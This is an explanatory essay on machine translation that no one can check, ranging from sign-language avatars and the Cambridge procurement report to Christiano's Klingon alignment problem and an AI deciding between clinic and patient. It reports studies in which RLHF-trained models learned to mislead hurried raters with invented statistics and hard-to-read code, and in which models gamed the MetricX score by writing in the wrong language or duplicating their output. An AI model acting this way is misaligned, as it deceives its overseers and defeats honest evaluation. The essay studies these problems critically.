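Avatars have improved since then, at least in appearance. *PHOSA* (2026) presents a photorealistic avatar and compares it with a plain computer-generated figure. Among 20 native Deaf respondents, 84 percent of the answers on visual appeal favoured the realistic one. Respondents were also asked which video best allowed people to understand the signing, but the survey did not test their understanding. Realism is the one improvement a hearing buyer can see, so it may increase the buyer's confidence more than it increases a Deaf viewer's understanding.

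*SeRV* (2026) asked five professional signers of American Sign Language to choose which of three systems best conveyed the meaning of each of 20 texts. They saw the English text beside the avatars, so they already knew what the signing was meant to say. Even the best of the three systems could be hard to follow for a passenger who has only the avatar. In the larger *SignGPT* study, 12 Deaf people rated answers to 1,000 signed questions, with three people judging each one. Their instructions were to ignore faults in the rendering as far as possible. This helps researchers judge the language separately from the animation, but a passenger who sees a blurred hand might not be able to tell whether it means 3 or 13.

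In a more demanding test, researchers asked 24 native signers of Chinese sign language to watch both AI-generated and human signing and put what they saw into their own words. Four Deaf co-researchers helped to design the evaluation over five workshops, according to A11y Paradise, a website that summarises accessibility research. The test covered statements, questions and negative sentences, and measured spatial grammar, facial expression and mental effort as well as comprehension. A buyer could learn much more from such a test than from a vote on which avatar looks best.

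Automatic scores are not yet a good substitute for viewers. *Meaningful Pose-Based Sign Language Evaluation* (2025) compared several scores and found that the most consistent one relied on translating the signing back into text. *SiLVERScore* (2025) warns that this step introduces inaccuracies, because text is a poor match for a visual language. The two findings are compatible because, as with written translations, a score may rank whole systems sensibly and still miss an individual error, such as a neutral face that turns a question into a statement.

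### China's broadcast avatars

China has shown avatars to large audiences without waiting for such tests. In 2020 its broadcasting regulator proposed a plan for sign language avatars, partly because interpreters were scarce. By the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing, several major television channels were using avatars to translate live coverage.

The Deaf professor and their team transcribed the avatars' signing from those broadcasts, translated it back and compared it with the original speech. A significant amount of key information was missing or distorted. Deaf people had trouble understanding the signing whether they watched the video or read the transcript, which suggests that better animation alone would not have solved the problem. The article gives no error rate, so these avatars are hard to compare with the one in Berlin. They were most popular with media and online commentators outside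 the Deaf community.

The professor had also advised a large Chinese technology company on the avatar it sold. The company's own development team could not judge the quality of the work done by the outside firms it had hired, and it did not fully accept the professor's warning that the product would disappoint users. Some companies advertised with videos of real people and then released an immature AI version, so even a buyer who asked a Deaf colleague to check the advertisement could have been misled.

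### The Cambridge report on buying BSL systems

British public bodies have started to use AI signing for rail disruption notices and for some education and health websites. In *BSL Is Not for Sale*, Hickman, Hagerty and Powell (2025) argue that the problems start with how these bodies buy it. The report comes from a research centre at the University of Cambridge, and the chair of the British Deaf Association co-wrote the foreword.

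Hickman and colleagues describe a public body that wants to cut costs or make up for a shortage of interpreters. Its specification sets no proper standard for the language, so the supplier trains its system on whatever recordings it can get. Deaf people first see the product when it is nearly finished, and their comments come too late to change much. At one government roundtable, a company demonstrated its system to ministers and Deaf organisations. The signing fell short of basic communication standards, though Hickman and colleagues note that such systems can look functional to people who do not know BSL.

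They expect five kinds of harm, and the evidence for them varies.

| Harm | How it would come about | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate signing | Suppliers rely on glosses, models built for English, or videos of interpreters, who sign more deliberately than Deaf people usually do | Research on training data, but no error rates for systems in British use |
| Distortion of BSL | Avatars drop facial expressions and regional signs, and hearing people take the result for the real language | Mainly argument |
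| Harm to Deaf children's development | Families or schools rely on avatars instead of fluent signers | Research on children with too little early language, but none on avatars |
| Loss of interpreters | Avatars reduce demand, and interpreters leave public work | Reports on interpreters' present conditions; the rest is a prediction |
| Loss of trust | Deaf people conclude that nobody cared about their experience | Research on exclusion and on other AI systems |

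Hickman and colleagues brought together existing research and measured nothing themselves. They are careful about children, writing only of what could happen if avatars became a child's first contact with BSL. Their claim that better procurement could prevent every harm is less careful, because they give no example of a public body that has tried their method and compared the results. They also say that the barriers are procedural, not technical or financial, but the Berlin avatar's missing lip movements were a technical barrier, and several of the report's own proposals would need new funding.

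The eight recommendations are:

1. Buyers should set standards specific to BSL, involve Deaf linguists in design, testing and evaluation, and make suppliers disclose their training data.
2. Deaf experts should help to assess the likely effects before a purchase, including whether AI is suitable at all.
3. Contracts should measure users' satisfaction and trust as well as technical performance, and buyers should consider a supplier's record with Deaf communities.
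4. The Cabinet Office and the government's purchasing agency should issue guidance on buying AI for BSL.
5. The government should fund a national network of BSL experts whom public bodies can consult.
6. Government and health service digital teams should have permanent Deaf advisory groups with the power to make decisions.
7. An independent body with a Deaf majority should investigate complaints and publish its findings.
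8. Every public body that uses such a system should report on its performance each year, in a form accessible in BSL.

The first recommendation would do most to make the avatar's translation checkable. A Deaf linguist who reads English and signs BSL can compare the original with the avatar's version, which neither the hearing official nor a viewer without the English text can do. The complaints body would give Deaf viewers somewhere to complain other than the organisation that used the avatar. South Africa's Deaf federation could complain only to the party that had used the interpreter.

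It is less clear how much power Deaf people would have over a purchase. Hickman and colleagues say that Deaf people must have genuine authority to halt the purchase, but also describe this as a right to *recommend* against AI, and say a public body that disagrees must explain why. A duty to explain is much weaker than a veto, but it would still give Deaf people more power than the readers who test medicine leaflets have, or than blind people gained from the accessiBe order, which protects the software's buyers.

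The legal argument for consulting Deaf people is also stronger than the one for giving them control. The BSL Act 2022 requires government departments to report on how they promote BSL, and equality law requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups. The equality regulator treats meaningful engagement with those groups as implicit in that duty. A public body would be in a weak legal position if it ignored Deaf people, but might not be if it consulted them properly and then overruled them.

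### Interpreter shortages and uses Deaf people might accept

The main argument for avatars is that human interpreters cannot be everywhere. Wasserroth and colleagues cite an estimate of 850 interpreters serving about 80,000 people in Germany, or one for every 94. *9th Workshop on Sign Language Translation and Avatar Technologies (SLTAT 2025)* calls interpreters the "gold standard" for healthcare and legal advice, but points to short conversations at shop counters and hotel desks, where nobody would book one.

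Hickman and colleagues accept that some areas and specialist fields lack interpreters, but dispute that this explains the whole problem. British interpreters report too little work, poor booking systems and public contracts that pay below the market rate. A hospital that cannot find an interpreter at the rate it offers may find one if it pays more. But higher pay would not put an interpreter at every hotel desk, so the case for avatars is strongest in brief everyday encounters.

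Hickman and colleagues distinguish translation, which someone can check and correct before release, from live interpreting. A railway can show a recorded notice to a Deaf translator first, but nobody can check the signing in advance when a doctor explains a diagnosis through an avatar, so they want more caution with live interpreting. They judged in 2025 that AI was not yet capable of doing it reliably. By late 2026 the vendor Signapse, in *AI Sign Language Translator*, was advertising real-time British and American signing for streams, signs and events. On a live stream, nobody reviews the signing beforehand and viewers cannot ask the avatar to explain.

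RNID suggests that most people might accept an avatar for public transport information but not for a cancer diagnosis. *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language* (Dalton-Reedy, 2026) quotes the chair of New Zealand's sign language board, who sees a very high risk in health and in court.

An avatar still has to work in the uses that Deaf people accept in principle. The Berlin avatar failed on train announcements, the kind of information that RNID thinks most people might accept from an avatar. Hickman and colleagues point out that even in an everyday setting such as a café, a misunderstanding can kill a customer with a severe allergy.

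For announcements that hardly vary, a railway might not need an avatar, because it could film a Deaf signer once and reuse the recordings. For the rest, it could show the written text beside the avatar, so that passengers who read it well can notice if the avatar signs the wrong platform. This would help only some deaf passengers, since the written language is a second language for many of them.

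Deaf people in Britain may soon be able to say more precisely which uses they want. In March, RNID's *Groundbreaking public dialogue on AI and BSL begins* (2026) announced a project in which BSL signers will learn about the technology from specialists and then advise the government, businesses and developers. Public research money pays for half of the project, and the other funders include the government, the health service and a research project on sign language AI. The organisers will have to keep the advice independent of funders who may want to buy or build such systems. The organisers were still recruiting participants in September, according to RNID's *BSL signers invited to take part in groundbreaking AI project* (2026), and have not yet reported any findings.

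## Training a translator that no one can grade: Christiano's Klingon problem

A public body that doubts an avatar's signing can ask a Deaf linguist who also reads English. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped develop training on human ratings, imagined a case in which no one knows both languages. His blog post *"Unsupervised" translation as a safety problem* (2020) treats translation as a small example of a wider problem, that AI systems learn things their trainers do not know and cannot check.

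### Fluency without a reason to translate

Suppose developers have a great deal of text in English and in Klingon, imagined here as an alien language, but no sentence in both and nobody who speaks both. They train a language model on the mixture until it writes either language fluently. Christiano asks what kind of training would then make the model try its best to translate Klingon into English. He would accept an explanation where a word has no exact equivalent. The model could say that the word means a small animal, perhaps something like a frog, and add that the translation is uncertain.

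A language model learns by predicting the next word. Its training score here is

Σ log *p*(next Klingon word | Klingon text so far) + Σ log *p*(next English word | English text so far)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. To do well on the first sum, the model has to pick up a lot about what Klingon words mean, for example that the frog-like animal lives in ponds. But neither sum compares a Klingon sentence with an English one. A model that explains the animal correctly and a model that calls it a kind of boat can get the same score, as long as they predict both languages equally well.

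Developers usually supply the missing incentive by having people rate the model's answers, then training the model to give highly rated answers more often. But an English speaker who rates translations from Klingon, like the patient with the Somali leaflet, can judge fluency but not adequacy. Her rating *r*(*e*) depends only on the English text *e*, because she cannot read the Klingon. The English text with the highest rating is therefore the same for every Klingon sentence, and a model trained purely on her ratings could ignore the Klingon. A real rater would object to getting the same answer every time, and might know that the text comes from, say, a medical leaflet. The model would then have to write convincing medical leaflets, but it still wouldn't have to translate the Klingon.

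Researchers can also train translation software without matched texts. One common method uses back-translation and rewards the software for recovering the original sentence. This reward would not penalize errors that cancel out on the way back, as *alta* did. Christiano found such methods impressive, but his main complaints were that they could not produce a model able to describe its uncertainty or explain a difficult expression to a reader. He also saw no reason to think that they drew on everything the model had learned.

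### Debate, dictionaries and a helper

One remedy Christiano considers is debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Suppose one model claims that the Klingon word "qapla" means "great success" and the other claims "minor success". Each could cite sentences that contain the word, but the judge would need to understand the rest of each sentence, and the debaters may disagree about that too. The evidence is also spread thinly over thousands of sentences. A fluent Spanish speaker can't list the conversations from which she learned a word's meaning, and a language model may be no better at it.

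Christiano has more hope for a helper, though he calls it a "vague hope" rather than a concrete proposal. It would work as follows:

1. Developers train a second model, the helper, to explain Klingon phrases in English.
2. They show a person some Klingon text and ask her to predict the next word, using the helper's explanations.
3. They adjust the helper so that her predictions improve.
4. She uses the same helper to grade proposed translations, and her grades train the translator.

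Nobody has to speak Klingon to mark the predictions in step 2, because the Klingon text itself contains the right answers. But good predictions do not guarantee good explanations. A commenter on the post imagined a list of fruit in which the next word is Klingon for "pineapple". The helper could tell the person which word to write, and she would predict it correctly without learning anything about Klingon. To prevent this, developers would have to favour helpers that explain meanings over helpers that pass on answers, and Christiano admits that nobody had a credible way to build in that preference.

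Other commenters proposed simpler solutions. In one, two debaters each write an English–Klingon dictionary, and a judge picks a random passage and decides which dictionary helped more. A commenter who appears to be Christiano objected that a dictionary leaves out most of what a speaker knows. He added that the best measure of help is whether the judge predicts the next word correctly, which leads back to the helper. He also conceded that his post was a little too pessimistic about translation, where it might be enough to assume that the helper should mostly explain what terms mean.

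Another suggestion was to have the model complete a sentence such as "The researchers analysed this Klingon phrase and concluded that it roughly means". At best, this would predict what human researchers would conclude after studying Klingon, including their mistakes. A third commenter suggested translating English into Klingon and rewarding continuations to which the model assigns high probability after a correct opening passage. This would reward natural Klingon that fits the context, but it would do little to catch a dosing error, since "two days" and "two weeks" are both plausible in a leaflet about aspirin.

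The most practical reply came from a later commenter, who argued that developers could train the model on pairs that people can grade, such as English and Chinese, and expect its good habits to carry over to Klingon. The main objection comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report in which Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu generalised the problem. Training might produce a model that reports what it has learned, or one that predicts what a human grader would believe. The two give the same answers wherever the graders are right, so developers can't tell from good marks in Chinese which one they have built.

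One reader complained that the title made bad translation itself sound dangerous, and Christiano changed "safety problem" to "(intent) alignment problem". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he defined an intent-aligned AI as one that "is trying to do what you want it to do". He was mainly concerned about later systems that know things no human knows. If such a system predicts that a business plan will make money, the user can trust the prediction blindly, or ignore it and perhaps lose out to competitors who trust it. Hiring better-informed raters helps only if someone has the information needed to judge the system's output.

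### Languages and subjects that come close

For real languages, somebody can nearly always judge the translation. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition for translation systems, and its organisers have found people to judge translations into Maasai and Bhojpuri. In March, *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced new pairs from English into Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, and WMT (2026) promises human evaluation of the systems. Ladin has only tens of thousands of speakers, in the Italian Alps, but nearly all of them also speak Italian or German.

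Reaching such people takes money and time. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025) reports human evaluation for only half of that year's 30 language pairs. Training takes many more ratings than a competition does. If a developer needed 50,000 ratings at two minutes each, it would pay for about 1,670 hours, roughly one person's working year. At a hypothetical $40 an hour, that comes to about $67,000 per language. A large AI company could easily afford this for Somali, but a thousand languages would cost about $67 million, so for most languages the obstacle is the budget rather than a lack of bilingual people.

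Christiano's analogy also assumes plenty of Klingon text, so his model has learned the meaning and only lacks an incentive to report it. For a real language with little text, a model may not have learned the meaning at all. *Proceedings for the Ninth Workshop on Technologies for Machine Translation* (2026) include a test of several small language models on Ligurian, Sardinian and four other languages of Italy. The models struggled to translate in both directions, and further training did not improve a small model. Better incentives would not help a model translate a word it hasn't learned, though they would make it report that it can't.

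Undeciphered scripts have no bilingual readers, but usually too little text survives to make a model fluent. Fewer than ten thousand signs survive of Linear A, the script of Minoan Crete, which is far too few. Whale recordings could be plentiful enough, though it is unclear how much there is to translate.

Specialist subjects come closer to the hard version. If 2,000 people read both English and a minority language well, and one adult in 5,000 is a cancer doctor, the expected number of bilingual cancer doctors is 0.4. A hospital could still have a translator and a doctor check a chemotherapy leaflet together. The translator would explain what the text says, and the doctor would judge whether it is right. This fails only when nobody understands the subject, such as when an AI system explains in English a discovery that no human has yet worked through.

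### Raters who run out of time

Training can go wrong even when raters are less helpless than the rater in the Klingon problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people who had the evidence in front of them but too little time to use it. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard form of training on human ratings.) Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge a computer program, which they could run on their own tests.

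The researchers knew the right answers, so they could compare what people approved with what was correct, both before and after training each model. In two of the three versions, the training reward came from software that imitated human ratings. In the third, which involved programs, it came from the two simplest available tests, because a pilot had shown that people mostly rely on a few simple tests.

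| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in human approval, in points | Wrong answers people accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, ratings of general chatbot answers | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise isn't due to easier questions. People used their full three minutes on the questions and slightly more time on the programs, so reduced effort doesn't explain it either. After training, the model backed wrong answers with invented statistics that looked authoritative, and its arguments contained contradictions less often. Its faulty programs were harder to read but passed every test the students wrote.

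When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, the same kind of training improved correctness, and the model misled people far less often when it was wrong. This is good evidence that the weak raters, not the training method, caused the problem. However, the models were small ones from 2023 and neither task was translation, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's systems. The raters were also in a better position than the Klingon one, because they could have found the errors with a few more hours.

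### Systems trained on the score that judges them

Translation developers often replace human raters with quality estimation software, which is cheap and always available. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used one of the best such programs, MetricX, to train a language model without any human translations. MetricX scores run from −25 for the worst translation to 0 for a perfect one. In one example, the task was to translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese. A Korean translation scored −2.36 and an English paraphrase −3.08, so MetricX barely penalized either for being in the wrong language.

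Training on the score alone raised the share of answers in the wrong language from 7.67 percent to 92.43 percent. A smaller model learned to write its translation twice. MetricX can also compare a translation with a human one when one is supplied, and it apparently processed the second copy as the human translation.

Any reader would notice these errors at once, but the software used in place of a reader missed them. Liu and colleagues fixed the training in two steps. First, they used a program that recognises languages to give the lowest possible score to answers in the wrong language, which cut the error rate to 3.96 percent. The answers were then too long, averaging 79 word fragments against 62 in human translations, because the model added things. They then used a second program to check whether each word had a counterpart in the other text, and the average fell to 65.

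In a blind comparison of English-to-Kannada translations, people preferred the repaired model in 51 percent of cases and the original in about 10 percent. But the researchers could write each repair only because they had seen the fault. A translation with "two days" in place of "two weeks" would probably pass both checks, because it is in the right language, has the right length and has a counterpart for every word.

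They also tried six strengths of the word check, including zero. The version without the check had the best MetricX score but the least overlap with human translations, so a developer who watched only the training score would have chosen it.

Scores can mislead even without further training. Many systems produce several candidate translations and use a score to choose among them. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, had a model write 20 Chinese versions of each English sentence, then picked the one that scored highest on COMET, a widely used metric. The average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4. A gain of that size would normally mean that people prefer the new system more than nine times in ten. Yet BLEU, an older metric that counts words and phrases shared with a human translation, fell from 44.5 to 40.2.

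The fall in BLEU shows that COMET exaggerates the improvement when it is also used to choose the translations. It doesn't prove that the translations got worse, since earlier tests with human judges found that this kind of selection helps. Switching to another score only partly solves the problem. Pombal and colleagues found that scores related to COMET were inflated too, and that language models used as judges favoured the translations they had picked. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) reports a larger gap with 256 candidates, where COMET rose by 8 points and BLEU fell by half a point. The organisers of the WMT competition warned entrants about this in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) and let human judgments replace the automatic ranking.

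A clinic comparing translation systems will often see such scores in a vendor's brochure. It should ask whether the vendor used the same score, or a similar one, to build the system.

### Language models as graders

In 2025, WMT tested automatic graders against human judgments in 16 language pairs. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report that large language models were best at identifying which translation system was better overall. On individual passages, however, three older and simpler scores did best, all of which compare the translation with one by a professional.

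The clinic can't use those simpler scores to check its leaflet, because calculating them requires a correct Somali version, and if the clinic had one it wouldn't need the test. Even the WMT organisers had no Maasai reference translations ready when the evaluation began.

Special test sets exposed other faults. The graders agreed poorly with people's judgments on languages with little text, and could give high scores to fluent sentences that had nothing to do with the original. A model trained on such a grader would learn to write sentences like these. Lavie and colleagues also found the graders far worse than people at marking which words were wrong and how serious each error was.

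Graders have improved since then, but the evidence still depends on bilingual people. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, the programme of this year's conference, lists an overview whose title calls small open models "competitive" as graders, and separate work on graders for Indian languages with little text. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) presents a grader that ranked machine translations corrected by people first or second in every language pair where they appeared. Translations people wrote from scratch came about thirteenth on average. *FACET* leaves it to the human judges to determine whether the corrected texts were more polished or the grader gives higher scores to wording close to what machines write.

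### Testing whether a model's doubts are real

A translator that cannot be graded on every sentence would still be useful if it reliably flagged the sentences it might have got wrong. The usual test is whether the model's confidence is calibrated. Of the translations it gives 80 percent confidence, bilingual judges should find about 80 percent correct.

A model's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated without showing the clinic which sentences to check. If 90 of 100 sentences are correct and the model gives each one a confidence of 90 percent, the scores are calibrated, but they don't help the clinic find the ten faulty sentences. For that, the faulty sentences must get lower scores than the correct ones.

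Developers can reward honest reports with the right scoring rule. Let *q* be the chance that a translation is correct and *p* the confidence the model states. If the penalty is (1 − *p*)² for a correct translation and *p*² for a wrong one, the average penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. With *q* at 0.6, stating 60 percent costs 0.24 on average, and claiming certainty costs 0.40.

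Other rewards encourage bluffing. In the experiment on misled raters, people who claimed full confidence earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong. Those who claimed 75 percent confidence earned $4 or $2, and those who said they were unsure earned $2. Someone with a 60 percent chance of being right would average $5.80 by claiming certainty and $3.20 by claiming 75 percent. Wen and colleagues chose these payments to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the answers as true probabilities. A rater who prefers confident translations gives a model much the same incentive to overstate its confidence.

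The scoring rule needs someone to decide which translations are correct, so it cannot be used on Klingon, but two weaker tests can. Testers could have the model translate the same sentence twenty times. If it gives four different meanings for a word, each with 95 percent confidence, its stated confidence is too high. They could also replace a Klingon word with an invented one that appears nowhere in the training text. If the model confidently defines the invented word, instead of marking it as unfamiliar or its meaning as a guess from context, it is presenting a guess as knowledge. Neither test catches a mistake that the model makes every time, like the Tigrinya "insecticide" for antibiotics.

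Some of this has been measured, mostly on other tasks. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The two matched closely before the final stage of training, which included human feedback, and clearly less well after it. In translation, Marina Fomicheva and colleagues found in 2020 that a translation system's own probabilities predicted human ratings of its output about as well as software trained on such ratings did. The language pairs they tested included Nepali to English and Sinhala to English, for which little matched text existed.

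That result is encouraging because it suggests that a system's internal signals contain usable information about its errors, but a chatbot's answer may not reflect this information when someone asks how sure it is. A paper in the 2026 WMT programme covers the confidence that language models state when they grade translations, but stated confidence may be accurate in grading and still too high in translating. For a language like Somali, a developer could test the translator directly by paying bilingual speakers to judge a few hundred translated sentences and comparing their verdicts with the confidence the model stated for each one.

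## How an AI should weigh the buyer against the recipients: one clinic's request worked through

A translation system that knows which of its sentences are doubtful still has to decide whom to tell. Suppose the clinic with the Somali leaflets gives an AI a one-page discharge sheet at two in the afternoon and asks for a Somali version. The patient goes home at four. Nobody at the clinic reads Somali, and two lines of the English cause trouble:

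- "Apixaban 5 mg in two doses daily."
- "Call us at once if you have tarry stools."

Apixaban is a blood thinner. The line could mean 5 mg a day, split into two doses of 2.5 mg, or two doses of 5 mg. Doctors commonly prescribe the higher dose, but they give the lower one to some patients who are old, weigh little or have kidney trouble. The sheet gives no age, weight or test results, so the AI cannot tell which dose the doctor meant. Too much apixaban makes bleeding more likely, and too little leaves the patient less protected against a clot.

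Tarry stools are black and sticky, and can be a sign of bleeding in the gut. The AI understands the English term but is unsure how to say it in Somali. Many readers might take the phrase it would choose to mean "dirty stools".

A doctor at the clinic can settle the dose in a minute by opening the patient's chart, but nobody there can say whether the Somali phrase is clear. The clinic would need a Somali speaker to check it, unless the AI avoids the term and describes the stools instead.

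The AI could translate the text without comment, translate it and flag its doubts to the clinic, ask before translating, correct the dose without being asked, add a note to the patient, or refuse. The right choice depends partly on whom the AI is working for.

### The case for letting the clinic decide

The doctor chose the drug and is responsible for the treatment. The clinic has the chart and knows whether an interpreter will go through the sheet with the patient or the pharmacist has already explained the dose, while the AI has only one page. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives this lack of context as one reason for detailed rules, because a model rarely has information about the user's full situation, what will happen to its output, or what safeguards exist elsewhere. If the patient bleeds, she can sue the clinic, and the doctor, who unlike the AI holds a licence,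 may have to answer to a licensing board.

Deference also limits the damage from an AI's own bad ideas. One translator with an odd theory about blood thinners affects a few dozen patients, but the same theory in a widely used model could affect patients at thousands of clinics.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, developers' instructions, users' instructions, and guidelines, which context is enough to override. A clinic that types its request into ChatGPT is a user, and one that builds the model into its own software is a developer. Pasted documents have no authority unless someone with authority grants it. The order does not include a patient who only receives the sheet.

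OpenAI defends the arrangement on grounds of freedom. It argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone.

Other parts of the Spec do cover the patient. In the 2025 version, OpenAI wanted models to consider the likely goals of third parties when interpreting an instruction, to disturb non-users as little as possible, and by default not to mislead third parties. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Spec's five values include minimising harm, which covers the foreseeable consequences of what a model does, and care, which covers the circumstances of the people affected. Care also means following relevant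 professional norms, which for a translation would presumably include translators' norms.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions line by line and finds the chain of command, which sets the order of authority, fundamentally the same. Users can now explicitly override the rule on controlling side effects, which used to be a root rule, and this change could matter to recipients. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not show what OpenAI wants in hard cases.

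In its January 2026 announcement, Anthropic lists the priorities for its Claude models in order: not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI, being ethical, following the company's guidelines, and being helpful to the businesses and users the models work with.

The AI has good reason to defer to the clinic about the dose, because the clinic knows what the doctor prescribed. It has little reason to defer about the Somali phrase for the stools, because the clinic can't judge whether the phrase is right. Even on the dose, the clinic can use what it knows only if it learns that there is a question. Anyone who wants the clinic to decide should therefore want the AI to report both doubts.

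### Loyalty to author, client and reader

Translation scholars have had a version of this argument. In the 1970s Hans Vermeer, a German translation theorist, proposed that a translation's purpose should determine how to translate. Christiane Nord, who worked in the same tradition, warned that if the client sets the purpose, a translator can justify whatever the client wants. From 1989 she added a second requirement, which she called loyalty.

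Nord uses "loyalty" for the translator's duty to the author, the client and the reader, and "faithfulness" for a relation between texts. A loyal translator may change a good deal if the purpose calls for it, but she may not leave any of these people with a false idea of what she has done. If the client wants something that would deceive the author or the readers, Nord expects the translator to argue and, if necessary, turn the job down.

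On the discharge sheet, the author is the doctor, the client is the clinic's manager and the reader is the patient. The doctor meant a particular dose, and a translator who guesses may present a different one as hers. The manager expects a sheet that is safe to hand out, and the patient expects her doctor's instructions in Somali. None of them can check the translation, because only the translator can read both texts. This gives Nord's position a foundation the others lack, since the translator's duties come from what she alone knows and do not depend on who pays her or who is most vulnerable.

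Professional codes turn this into working rules. Under the code of the Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators, practitioners may not add, omit or alter content, and should ask when something is unclear. In the United States, the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care published a code in 2004 that allows an interpreter to act as the patient's advocate if the patient's health, well-being or dignity is at risk, but only after careful thought and if less intrusive steps have failed. Under the council's standards of practice, an interpreter who asks a question of her own tells everyone present that she is doing so.

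Loyalty to three people doesn't settle whose interests come first when they want different things. Nord relies on the translator to negotiate, which requires a client who replies and a translator who can afford to lose the job. An AI loses nothing by turning work down, but the patient may then go home without a sheet in Somali.

### The case for putting the patient's safety first

People usually let a customer decide because the customer bears the consequences of a bad choice. But if the manager accepts a doubtful translation, the patient could take the wrong number of tablets. The patient did not choose the AI, cannot offer to pay more for a second check, and may never learn that there was a choice.

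Medical ethics is designed for this kind of dependence. The Declaration of Geneva, the World Medical Association's modern successor to the Hippocratic oath, makes the patient's health the doctor's first consideration. An AI translator is not a doctor, but patients follow its sentence about the dose as they would a doctor's spoken instruction, and a mistake in either does the same harm.

Courts have also held professionals liable to people who never hired them. In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), a bean seller hired public weighers, who gave the buyer a certificate that overstated the weight. New York's highest court made the weighers repay the buyer because they knew he would rely on the certificate. In *White v Jones* (1995), Britain's highest court held a solicitor liable to two daughters who lost their inheritance because he had been slow to draw up their father's new will.

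The closest case to the clinic's is *Reed v. Bojarski* (2001), from New Jersey. At a company's request, a doctor gave a man an employment medical examination, and a chest X-ray showed a possible sign of cancer. The doctor reported it to the company but not to the man, who later died of Hodgkin's disease. The state's supreme court held that informing the buyer was not enough and that the doctor had to tell the man himself.

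These cases give a patient's advocate only limited support. New York's court limited the idea in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), refusing to hold accountants liable for carelessness to a lender they had not known would rely on their work. That limit would not help the clinic's translator, since the reader of a discharge sheet is one known patient. More seriously, the weighers and the solicitor had only failed to do carefully what their clients had asked for, and neither case gave anyone a right to overrule a client. *Reed* did require the doctor to speak to the person affected, but he had examined the man himself and had a medical finding to report, whereas the AI has only a question about what another person wrote.

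### Whose instructions and whose interests

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing who may tell the AI what to do with whose welfare it has to consider. The clinic's patient gives no instructions about the sheet, but the AI has to consider her welfare because the sheet is for her.

Paediatricians also treat one person on the instructions of another. A parent brings the child, agrees to the treatment and pays, and the child cannot dismiss the doctor. The doctor mostly follows the parent's instructions, because the parent knows the child and nearly always wants her to get well. But the treatment is for the child, so the doctor refuses an instruction that would seriously harm her.

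The clinic's role is roughly the same as the parent's. It can choose a formal or friendly tone, decide whether to include the section on diet, and say which dose the doctor meant. The patient's interests help settle anything the clinic has left open and limit what the clinic can ask for, but they do not give the AI permission to run her treatment.

The distinction also explains why "warn the user and then let her decide", which is roughly how Mowshowitz summarises OpenAI's current position, fits this case imperfectly. In one example from the new Spec, a person may regret sending an angry email, and the regret would be mostly her own. A manager who ignores a warning about apixaban risks somebody else's health, so the AI has less reason to defer.

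### Six responses to the clinic

The table applies each position to the dose line.

| What the AI does | The clinic decides | Loyalty to all three | The patient's safety first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translates silently | Wrong, because the clinic cannot decide what it does not know about | Wrong, because it may misreport the doctor | Wrong, because the patient may take the wrong dose |
| Translates and flags the doubt to the clinic | Right | Right | Right if someone reads the flag before she leaves |
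| Asks first | Right if someone can answer in time | Right | Best, unless she leaves with nothing while the AI waits |
| Corrects the dose unasked | Wrong, because that is prescribing | Wrong, because it changes the doctor's message | Wrong, because the "correction" may be the error |
| Adds a note to the patient | Only if the clinic agrees | Only if everyone knows who wrote it | Tempting if the clinic does not answer |
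| Refuses | Wrong, except where a root rule requires it | A last resort | Usually wrong, because she cannot read the English |

Under all three positions, the AI is right to tell the clinic and wrong to translate without comment or make corrections without being asked. Pharmacists have long handled unclear prescriptions the same way. They phone the prescriber rather than guess or quietly change the dose, although they owe the patient as much care as anyone does.

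OpenAI's 2025 Spec likewise said a model should lean towards asking before any costly step if the user might have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not".

The choice between flagging and asking depends on what the clinic does with a flag. Suppose the AI meets 100 dose lines like this one and its preferred reading is right in 80. If it translates silently, 20 patients get the wrong dose. If it flags each doubt but staff overlook one flag in four, 5 patients get the wrong dose. If it asks and waits for the answer, no patient gets the wrong dose because of a misreading, but staff have to answer 100 questions. At two minutes each, that takes 200 minutes, or ten minutes for every wrong dose prevented, which is little time to spend when the drug is a blood thinner.

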